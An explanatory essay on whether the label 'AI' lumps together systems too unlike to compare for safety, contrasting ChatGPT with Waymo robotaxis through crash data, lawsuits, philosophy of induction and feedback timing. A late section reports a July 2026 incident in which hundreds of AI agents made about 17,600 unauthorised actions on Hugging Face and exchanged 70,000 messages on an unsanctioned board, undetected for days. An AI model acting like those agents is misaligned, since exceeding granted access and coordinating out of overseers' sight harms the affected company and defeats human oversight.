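# Does the label "AI" group technologies too unlike to compare for safety?

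## What does the label "AI" cover, and how do a chatbot and a robotaxi work?

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) covers many kinds of computer systems. Some write text or make images, and others control cars, robots or industrial equipment. Engineers, lawyers, journalists and regulators discuss the dangers of all of them as "AI safety", and they often apply lessons from one kind of system to another. A chatbot and a robotaxi illustrate the range of these systems.

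Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, they had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same cities. Over the full distance, that is about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault.

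The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, in August 2025. They say that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over months and thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Other suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week of October 2026.

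Both stories count as news about AI safety. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that filed three suits against OpenAI that month, lists "AI Safety" among its issues. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Mary Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), drew lessons for language models from car crashes. Tangermann's *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical* appeared under a quoted remark that people would be dead if Waymo worked only as well as ChatGPT.

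### Where the name came from

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a summer study he wanted to hold there. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that scientists could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. Their seven topics included "neuron nets" and creativity, but none concerned steering a vehicle or a machine.

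Steering belonged to cybernetics, another science of the day, in which Norbert Wiener and others studied how animals and machines direct themselves toward goals. McCarthy later recalled, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". Universities then split the two groups between departments. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, quotes Allen Newell, another founder of AI, as recalling that the people who worked on "continuous" systems went to electrical engineering and the AI people went to computer science. The "continuous" group included the researchers who built neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units whose connection strengths change during training.

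The meaning of the label has changed a good deal since. People have tended to stop using it for a problem once ordinary software could solve it. Chess programs on a phone now beat grandmasters, and Haigh remarks that we have agreed that neither playing chess nor planning a route needs intelligence. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a route-finding method whose three creators became prominent figures in AI. But Edsger Dijkstra's earlier and closely related method for the same job came from outside the field.

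Neural networks moved the other way, from the margins of AI to its centre. By 2023, Haigh wrote, "AI" referred almost exclusively to neural networks that train on large data sets to recognise or generate patterns. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, he reported that anyone at his university who mentioned artificial intelligence almost certainly meant generative AI. The computer scientist Michael Jordan, in a passage reproduced on the web page *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, found it ironic that Wiener's programme, which included statistics and control theory, now dominates under the name McCarthy coined. Haigh's table of the two eras contrasts rules that humans formulate with systems that train themselves on masses of data. Three entries are the same in both columns, including "Applied to an arbitrary collection of technologies".

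### How a chatbot works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a generative model, which means that developers train it on data to produce something new, in this case text. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Training begins with a very large body of writing. Software presents the model with a passage up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.4 if *p* was 0.25 and about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5, so better guesses get smaller penalties. The software shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next passage. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct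 answer is the token that comes next in it. Stanford HAI's *Brief Definitions of Key Terms in AI* (2022) lists this as self-supervised learning. Nobody writes down rules of grammar or facts about medicine for the model either, and whatever it learns of these is spread across its weights.

A model fresh from this stage is good at continuing a text, but that does not make it good at answering questions or declining dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the LLM until its answers score well with the second model. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, count this method among the dominant techniques for fitting a model to human values. They also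 describe two other protections: before release, testers try to provoke unsafe answers, and after release, monitoring software looks for dangerous inputs. The Raine case is partly about monitoring, because the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become and did not end them, according to a further report by Fortune (2025).

When a user sends a message, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 passes. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Many chatbots can now search the web, but a search only adds pages to the text the model continues.

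The answer then appears on a screen, and the reader decides what to do with it. That decision can have serious consequences. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes another lawsuit, this one over the death of a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that in January 2026 ChatGPT produced a day-by-day schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug within about 25 days. She took her last dose around February 10 and died about two days later. OpenAI says the model was an older one that it has since withdrawn, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

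### How a robotaxi works

A robotaxi is a control system. Such a system measures the state of a process, in this case a car's movement through traffic, and repeatedly acts to keep the process within bounds or bring it to a goal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who studied Waymo's crash rates for the company, describe its service as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 car does all the driving in the conditions its developer designed it for and does not depend on anyone inside to take over.

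The work falls into five steps, which the software repeats many times a second.

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings.
2. Perception. Neural networks turn those recordings into a list of objects, such as a car or a pedestrian, each with a position and a speed. Developers train these networks on images that people have labelled.
3. Prediction. For each moving object the software estimates where it is likely to be over the next few seconds. Some developers already use generative models for this step.
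4. Planning. The software selects a path and a speed for the car itself.
5. Actuation. Motors and valves turn the wheel, apply the brakes or feed in power. The sensors then record a scene that has changed, partly because the car has moved.

A June 2022 crash, which Cummings recounts in IEEE Spectrum, shows how the steps depend on one another. A robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, began a left turn between two other cars on a feasible path. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn too, although the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection, where the Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were hurt. On this account, perception detected the Prius and the brakes carried out the plan, but the plan was based on a wrong prediction.

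The car used that prediction to control its brakes without a person checking it first. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, and companies keep remote staff who can help a stuck car, but the car drives without waiting for a person to approve each move.

### Which parts are learned and which are written by hand

The learned parts of both products are neural networks, which is why Cummings can write that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. Engineers wrote the ordinary software around these networks line by line. Companies differ in how they divide the work between the networks and the hand-written software, and robotaxi firms publish little about their planners, so the table gives only the usual division.

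| | Chatbot | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | Predicting the next token; tone and refusals; spotting dangerous messages | Recognising objects; predicting how others will move; in some cars, much of the planning |
| Written by engineers | Picking each token from the probabilities; standing instructions to the model; what happens after a warning | Speed limits and safety margins; turning a path into steering and braking commands; when to give up and stop |

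Stanford HAI observes that hand-written procedures typically make up only a few parts of an AI system and that much of its behaviour comes from learning. This describes a chatbot well, but a robotaxi relies more on conventional engineering, which causes its own problems. Engineers have designed self-driving cars to stop when the software cannot resolve an uncertainty, which makes sense for the passenger but can block traffic. Cummings mentions a driver whose car was trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost their connection to the remote-operations centre.

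### Where the label ends

McCarthy defined AI in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which leaves open what counts as intelligent. People now tend to reserve the word for systems that learn, though lawmakers have written their own definitions.

Many control systems don't count as AI under that usage. A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, and it has no learned part. The word "robot" doesn't settle whether a machine counts as AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and Stanford HAI calls a fully pre-programmed factory robot "flexible, accurate, and consistent, but not intelligent". On the same page, it counts a hospital delivery robot that finds its own way through busy corridors as an autonomous system.

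Other AI systems neither generate content nor steer a machine. A bank's credit-scoring model learns from past loans to estimate whether an applicant will repay. A recommendation system learns from past clicks which videos to place at the top of a page. Programs that predict how proteins fold, for which researchers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, are also in this group. Recommendation systems fit the group least neatly, because what they show people affects what those people click later.

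### Terms for describing safety

That circular influence has a name in engineering. A *feedback loop* is an arrangement in which a system's actions change what it senses next, and so its next actions. Bajcsy and Fisac set a car and a chatbot side by side to show that both have one. Their car approaches stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating would not cause a collision at once, but a few moments later no amount of braking could prevent one, so the car has to brake while the road immediately ahead is still clear. Their chatbot is helping a child to prepare food. If it recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, and does not specify which sort of bowl, the trouble comes later, when the child picks a metal one. Both cases fit one equation:

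*s*(*t*+1) = *f*( *s*(*t*), *a*_AI(*t*), *a*_H(*t*) )

Here *s* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*_AI is what the AI system does (apply the brakes, or produce the next sentence) and *a*_H is what the person does. The next state depends on all three. A robotaxi measures the result of its own braking directly, while a chatbot receives only what the user types back. In the epilepsy case, the woman described her symptoms in the conversation, and The New York Times found at least 158 places where she expressed concern about the taper, according to City News Service.

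A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to injury or loss, and *harm* is the injury or loss itself. A car closing fast on a queue is a hazard, and a passenger's broken arm is harm. A wrong dosing schedule is a hazard as soon as it appears on the screen, but it does harm only if somebody follows it. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs. They treat these needs as hard constraints, separate from the preferences that a system satisfies as well as it can.

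A *failure mode* is a particular way a system goes wrong. One that surprised car engineers is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Those cars have driver assistance and are not robotaxis, but Cummings reports the same fault in many manufacturers' self-driving cars. A well-known failure mode of LLMs is fabrication. Haigh recalls the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who filed a brief full of well-formatted references to court cases that did not exist. When the other side challenged him, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it fabricated those too.

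*Exposure* is the amount of use over which people count harms. Waymo measures it in miles, and explains that a total alone would mislead because a growing fleet has more crashes even while its crash rate falls. For a chatbot, the unit could be users, conversations or messages. Bajcsy and Fisac cite 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT within a year of its release. A tally of lawsuits doesn't include a measure of use, so it gives no rate.

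A rate in turn needs a *comparator*, something to measure it against. Waymo uses human driving in the same cities, excluding freeways and giving extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The company concedes that no perfect comparison exists. One reason is that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, by NHTSA's estimate. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not for serious ones, and it thinks the human data probably miss more crashes than Waymo's data do.

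An *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work safely, such as places, speeds, weather and users. Waymo's mileage table lists five metropolitan areas, and its results apply to the streets it serves there. A general chatbot has no comparable boundary, since anyone can type anything into it. The nearest equivalent is a company's statement of what its product is for. OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. *From murders to suicides*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes a filing in the Raine case in which OpenAI attributes the harm partly to the boy's "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. The case is therefore partly a dispute over which uses OpenAI should have designed for.

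*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the situations it encounters in use. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Cummings expects similar errors when a fleet moves to a city with unfamiliar buses. Haigh ran a comparable test on ChatGPT using the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game show contestant does better by switching doors. He wrote six variants, each a word or two different from the original, in which switching no longer helped. The version of ChatGPT he used, which later models have replaced, advised him to switch every time.

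## What would make two technologies too unlike to compare?

The car that misjudged a bus and the chatbot that misjudged a puzzle may be two cases of one problem, depending on how alike two systems must be for a comparison to be useful. The best-known argument that the word "AI" invites bad comparisons is a thought experiment in *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bicycles, spacecraft and every other means of transport. People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When the media report after a breakthrough in rocketry that vehicles have become faster, customers call their dealers to ask when the new models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers cannot tell which claims to believe.

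The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think this describes our situation with "AI" rather well. Their example is ChatGPT and the software that banks use to assess loan applicants. In their view, the two differ in how they work, what people use them for, who uses them and how they fail.

### The vehicle argument step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The systems that people call AI differ in the ways that matter.
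2. Because of these differences, hardly any general statement is true of all of them.
3. People who have only the one word make general statements anyway, and they apply news about one kind of system to another.

The conclusion is that people should name the kind of system they mean.

In the loan example, a credit-scoring model produces a number about one applicant for a bank to act on, while ChatGPT produces text on any subject for anyone who asks. But how much two AI systems differ depends on which two one picks. A robotaxi's perception software and an LLM, for example, are both neural networks. Categories of AI also overlap in a way that bicycles and trucks don't. Dahlgren points out in *AI is not AI is not AI* that many systems belong to several categories at once, such as Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which is both a language model and a product of reinforcement learning.

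The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the second premise most strongly, in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. As Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes him, it would be impossible to say almost anything about "vehicles", because any statement would hold for only a small fraction of them. This goes too far even for vehicles, since all of them need energy to move, and an engineer can work out the carbon emissions per kilometre of a bicycle and of a truck. Readers find the environmental debate in the story absurd because they can make that comparison themselves and know the result. The people in the story go wrong by generalising about vehicles, but they could still compare a bicycle with a truck.

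The third premise fits the imaginary world better than the real one, where people also have the words "chatbot", "robotaxi" and "spam filter". Narayanan and Kapoor use narrower terms themselves. They are cautiously optimistic about generative AI, but they say that predictive AI, which forecasts such things as whether a defendant will commit another crime, often does not work at all. They call both technologies AI and still judge them differently, so people can use a broad word and compare carefully. The word may still make careless comparison easier, and psychologists have done experiments that bear on this.

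### Does the word change people's judgement?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two experiments in which they changed only the name of a system (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021, presented at the CHI 2022 conference on human-computer interaction).

In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it stood for on five-point scales. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, against 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". It also scored highest for human-like traits such as having intentions, although at 2.39 most people still leaned towards disagreeing. The participants then compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks. Their ratings did not differ significantly by term but differed greatly by task. They rated the systems slightly better than a human at assessing dangerous situations while driving and clearly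 worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues caution that asking for a comparison with humans may have hidden some of the terms' effect, because participants may have thought of every system as "not a human".

The second experiment had 622 participants. Each read a short story in which a system, acting without human intervention, either rated a call centre employee's work from recordings of his calls or assigned a factory employee a machine part to check. The system had a different name for each of six groups, and a seventh group read about a human manager instead. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme).

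| Who or what decides | Rating Chris's work | Assigning maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

Langer and colleagues say that the task matters more than the term. When the task was rating Chris's work, changing the name moved trust by up to 1.19 points, and people trusted "artificial intelligence" least. When the task was assigning maintenance, the name mattered less, and people trusted the statistical model least. Changing the task moved trust in "artificial intelligence" by 2.46 points, about twice the largest effect of a name.

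These results have limits. The participants were English speakers recruited online, mostly in Britain, and they gave their opinions without using a real system. The stories told them almost nothing about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when people have better information, for instance that a system proved accurate in 95 percent of test cases. The data date from before the release of ChatGPT, so people may now associate "artificial intelligence" with different things.

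*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested descriptions that make software sound human. Some combinations of product and wording appeared to influence trust more than the wording did alone, which again suggests that a word's effect depends on what the product does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. People who saw a label saying only that the system was AI had nearly the same opinions of the chatbot as people who saw no label, with every gap below 0.08 standard deviations. A label that warned specifically about flattery lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, though the labels had little effect on how far people followed the advice. This experiment tested disclosure, so it does not show whether a term other than "AI"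 would have had a different effect.

Together, the three experiments give the vehicle argument modest support. A name can change how much people trust a system they know little else about. None of the experiments tested whether people mistake news about one technology for news about another, as the customers who called their vehicle dealers did. To test that, researchers could tell some participants about a robotaxi's crash record and then ask all of them how far they would trust a chatbot's medical advice.

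### The case for keeping the word

In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) defended the broad term on practical grounds. He argued that people need an agreed name to discuss the technology, and they already know "AI". When he tried writing "large language models" instead, he had to explain the phrase at the start of every article. The narrower term was also starting to split into several, because newer models handled images too and some writers had begun to call them "large multimodal models". He added that researchers had used "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s, and he thought the definition in McCarthy's proposal still fitted well. A reply on the blog Screaming At My Screen, *Thoughts on "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence"*, observed that the meanings of words change, so an old definition doesn't settle how to use the term today.

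In the same post, Willison conceded several objections to the term "artificial intelligence". He had worried that it promises too much and makes readers think of science fiction, and he acknowledged that companies attach it to products to attract attention and money. He thought real harm begins when organisations use these systems to make decisions about people's lives because they assume the systems are trustworthy and intelligent, but he doubted that refusing to say "AI" would help prevent this. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologised for his tone, accepted that there are many good arguments against the term and called his use of it a personal choice.

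According to *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology announced in 2022 that she would stop using the terms "AI" and "machine learning" because the public may assume that the technologies are more capable than they are.

Willison's defence works well enough for deciding what to call the technology in conversation. It doesn't justify drawing conclusions about one system from another's behaviour, and he didn't claim that it did. Steinbrueck (2026), in *Talking about ‘AI’*, looks for a middle ground between lumping every system together and treating each as a separate case. She quotes the policy analyst Daniel Leufer, who advises being as specific as the point at issue requires. How specific a safety claim needs to be depends on the kind of comparison someone wants to make.

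### Two ways to be too unlike

Two systems can be too unlike to compare because they have no *common measure*, a unit for expressing and ranking the harms of both. They can also be too unlike because there is no *transfer of evidence* between them, so that a finding about one gives no reason to expect the same of the other. Two systems can have a common measure without transfer of evidence, or the reverse, though people often confuse these criteria.

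Two technologies can share a measure of safety even when evidence about one is almost no use for understanding the other. Suppose hospital pumps that deliver anaesthetic according to a formula written by an engineer cause two deaths in ten million hours of use, and robotaxis cause one in the same number of hours. By deaths per hour, the robotaxis are safer. But the pumps have no cameras or learned parts, so studying their faults would not help predict when a robotaxi will overlook a pedestrian.

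Suppose a company builds two products on the same LLM, one to draft court filings and one to answer questions about medicines. If testers find that the model invents court cases, they have good reason to check whether it also invents medical studies, because both products run on the same weights. But an invented case may cost a client money, while an invented study may lead a patient to take a dangerous dose. Measured by deaths per hour, the legal product would look harmless however much money its users lost. Ranking the two would require deciding how much lost money is as bad as an injury.

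Narayanan and Kapoor list several differences between ChatGPT and loan software. Differences in how the systems work and fail mostly affect whether evidence about one applies to the other, while differences in their uses and users mostly affect which harms to count. A city deciding whether robotaxis or electric scooters need stricter rules can therefore compare their injury rates even if the two have nothing mechanical in common, but an engineer who wants to apply a test result from one system to another needs a reason to think they behave alike.

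### When does a finding carry over?

Philosophers have studied that second problem as part of the theory of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), noticed that some observations support a generalisation and others don't, even when they have the same logical form. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think the next piece will. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the next man is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* says that learning by induction requires a distinction between *projectible* and non-projectible predicates. A predicate is a description such as "is copper", and it is projectible if observed cases count as evidence about unobserved ones.

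Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that logical form alone cannot determine which labels support predictions. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two labels lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman preferred "green" because it was better *entrenched*, meaning that people had used it, and other words for the same things, far more often in past predictions. "AI" is a popular label but does poorly by this standard. It has moved from chess programs to chatbots, so earlier predictions about "AI" were largely about other things.

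Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, explains that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. If people examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green, "jade is green" would look very well supported. But if they then discovered from their records that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite.

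Kim shows what would go wrong if people ignored this. Here *F* stands for Waymo's robotaxis, *H* for chatbots, and *G* for "safer than a person doing the same job".

1. Observations of many *F*s support "All *F*s are *G*".
2. Each of those observations is also a case of "Everything that is *F* or *H* is *G*", so it seems to support that too.
3. But "Everything that is *F* or *H* is *G*" implies "All *H*s are *G*".

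By this reasoning, Waymo's crash statistics would show that chatbots are safe, even though nobody had examined one. The word "AI" makes the second step easy to miss because it replaces the clumsy phrase "robotaxi or chatbot" with what sounds like a single kind of thing.

One objection is that any category can be split in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet African emeralds are still evidence about the rest. Kim replies that an "or" is fine when the things it joins are similar in the right way, as emeralds from different places are. For minerals, the similarity that matters is in their microstructure, which determines many of their other properties.

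Kim was mainly concerned with psychology. He argued that if pain depends on quite different physical mechanisms in humans and in Martians, a law about human pain need not hold for Martians, and there may be no single science of pain. Other philosophers, including McClamrock in *Emergence Unscathed*, reject this. Their dispute matters for AI because McCarthy also defined his subject by what machines can do, not by how they are built. Kim's worry does not apply to one example from control engineering. A long delay between sensing and acting can make a controller overshoot its target and swing back and forth, whether the controller is made of valves or software. Engineers can apply that finding from one machine to another because both have the delay that causes the problem.

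A finding about one system is evidence about another to the extent that whatever produced the result in the first is also present in the second. Neither a shared name nor a difference in materials settles whether the two systems have that cause in common.

### Three claims about AI

"AI is opaque" usually means that nobody can tell from examining a system why it gave a particular output. Steinbrueck traces this to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, and notes that generative AI has the same problem because it consists of such networks. The claim applies to both LLMs and a robotaxi's perception software, since both use neural networks. It does not apply to software that follows written rules, including the older programs that people once called AI and the hand-written parts of a robotaxi's software. A robotaxi that works in separate steps is also less opaque as a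 whole than its networks are, because it produces a list of objects and their predicted paths along the way. Investigators of the 2022 Cruise crash could point to the prediction that the Prius would turn, even if they could not say why the software had made it. A chatbot produces no comparable list before it replies.

The claim "AI is safer than people" fails the jade test badly. The strongest evidence for it in this comparison is Waymo's crash record, which comes from particular sensors, software and streets. Another company's robotaxi might be similar in the ways that matter, like emeralds from different continents, or only similar on the surface, like nephrite and jadeite. A regulator would need details of its design and driving record to tell. Waymo's record is not evidence that ChatGPT gives safe advice about medicines. The claim also lacks a clear measure once it includes chatbots,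 because it is unclear which people to compare them with. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug might otherwise have asked a doctor, a friend or nobody.

The claim that AI degrades when its surroundings change holds up better. Distribution shift can cause errors in any system that learns from examples, such as a chatbot, a robotaxi or a credit-scoring model. The error Cruise's software made with an articulated bus is therefore a reason to test a chatbot on unfamiliar questions, though Cummings and the transport researcher Steven Shladover disagree about how far such comparisons apply. Hand-written software can also fail when conditions change, as a tax program does when the law changes, but the cause there is an outdated rule that a programmer can find and replace.

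Even when two systems both learn, failures in one give us reason to expect trouble in the other, but we can't predict how much. Nobody can use ChatGPT's failures on Haigh's altered puzzles to estimate how many unusual buses a robotaxi will misjudge.

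## How fast does each system act, and how soon do its errors come to light?

A robotaxi corrects its steering several times a second, while a chatbot responds only when somebody types. This difference in "feedback speed" is a weaker reason than it seems to keep evidence about the two apart, because the phrase covers three different lengths of time, and a system can be fast by one and slow by another.

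- *Loop time* is the time from sensing to acting, after which the cycle repeats.
- *Time to harm* is the time between a wrong output and the injury or loss it leads to, within which someone could step in.
- *Detection delay* is the time until the developer or a regulator learns that a harm or an unauthorised act has occurred.

The table below gives these times for a robotaxi, a chatbot, a much faster controller and a software *agent*. An agent is a generative model that acts through software tools over many steps instead of only answering.

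The fast controller, from fusion research, is a neural network that held a plasma (a very hot, electrically charged gas) in shape by adjusting the magnets around it 10,000 times a second. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported the result in *Nature* in 2022. The robotaxi's loop time is an estimate based on the driving data Waymo releases to researchers, which it records at ten frames a second. A chatbot's loop includes the user's reading time, because its next input is the user's reply. A 300-token answer is about 225 words, which takes most adults about a minute to read.

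The agent's figure comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions for 9 to 13 July. That is an average of one action every 25 seconds over five full days. Hundreds of agents took part, so this is the pace of the whole group, and a single agent's loop time could be quite different.

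| System | Loop time | Time to harm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma controller | 0.0001 s | Thousandths of a second | Seconds, because the experiment stops |
| Robotaxi | About 0.1 s | 2 s, if it fails to brake for a stopped car 30 m ahead at 15 m/s | Often almost none for the company; up to 5 more days for the regulator after a serious crash |
| Chatbot | About a minute | Up to six weeks in the epilepsy case, on the parents' account | Until somebody complains or sues, if anybody does |
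| Software agent | One action per 25 s, for a group of hundreds | None, where the unauthorised access is itself the harm | 7 to 9 days (Hugging Face); up to eight weeks (Medicare) |

### Why nobody can approve each action of a car

The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes begin to work, and *a* is the rate at which they slow the car. During the delay the car keeps its speed and travels a distance of *vt*. It then takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels another *v*²/(2*a*).

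A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h, or about 34 mph) and braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops in about 16 metres. A delay of 0.2 seconds before braking, or two passes of the robotaxi's loop, adds 3 metres, for a total of about 19. A delay of 1.5 seconds, a common estimate for a driver taken by surprise, adds 22.5 metres, for a total of about 39.

If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car with the short delay stops about a metre before reaching her, while the car with the long delay reaches her at full speed because it has not begun to brake.

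The same formula shows how long a human supervisor would have to step in. A stopped car 30 metres ahead is 2 seconds away at this speed. Braking takes 16 of those metres, which leaves 14 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for the supervisor to notice the danger and act. If a remote worker needed 5 seconds to look at the camera picture and press a button, the car would travel 75 metres first. Approving every action would mean 12,000 approvals in a 20-minute ride, at ten actions a second.

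People therefore have to supervise a robotaxi mostly in advance, by testing it and limiting where and how fast it drives. During the ride, the checks have to be automatic. For example, a safety filter changes any planned action that could make harm unavoidable.

US brake standards leave out the delay. The current test measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the pedal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For driverless cars without pedals, NHTSA has proposed measuring it from the moment the software transmits the braking command. Both measurements begin after the driver or software has decided to brake, so they cover only the 16 metres. Two cars with the same test result could therefore stop 20 metres apart on the road.

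### When a person can check the output, and when not

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until somebody acts on it, which gives the reader a chance to check it. The lawyer Steven Schwartz had time to look up ChatGPT's invented cases in a legal database before he filed his brief. But the delay only helps if the reader has a reason to doubt the answer and an independent way to check it.

It helps less when the harm builds up over a long conversation, as the Raine family says it did over months. Each reply may look acceptable by itself. Bajcsy and Fisac's model of human–AI interaction allows for this possibility. It includes the state of the world and also the person's beliefs and intentions, which change with each thing the AI system produces. The system has to infer those beliefs and intentions from what the person types. The person is also poorly placed to notice the change, since they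 judge the next answer using the beliefs that have shifted.

Someone outside the conversation or monitoring software might notice. But Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a system must work out how to respond to a dangerous input as well as detect it. The Raine family alleges a failure of this kind, in which OpenAI's systems recognised the danger and let the conversations continue. If the allegation is true, faster detection alone would not have protected their son.

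An agent's output may take effect without anyone reading it first. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions from five days of activity. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 147 hours, or more than 18 working days, to review them. The agents also sent one another messages on an unsanctioned message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied the period from 7 to 13 July and identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 such messages. That averages about seven messages a minute over the week.

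Developers can still make an agent that works on websites pause before each action until someone approves it. This takes a lot of labour, and the agent loses much of the speed that makes it useful. Developers could require approval only for risky actions, but they would then need a way to identify those actions. Approving each action is impossible for a moving car, however many supervisors it has, because the car keeps moving while a person decides.

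### How soon does anyone find out?

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required car companies in the United States to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current deadlines. A company must report a crash within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For self-driving vehicles, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Reports of less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles are due on the 15th of the following month if the crashes meet certain conditions, such as expected damage of more than $1,000. That gives the company between 15 and 45 days. NHTSA has dropped an earlier one-day deadline for some crashes.

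The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the claim. NHTSA rejected a proposal for independent verification partly because it would delay important information.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a crash is only useful if the company learns of it. NHTSA explains in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that self-driving vehicles tend to have good recording equipment and data links, and that some manufacturers receive crash data almost immediately. Cars with driver assistance are usually privately owned, and many can record or transmit much less. Their manufacturer may hear about a crash late, from the owner, or never. Detection delay therefore varies a great deal even among cars, largely depending on whether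 the car sends data to its manufacturer.

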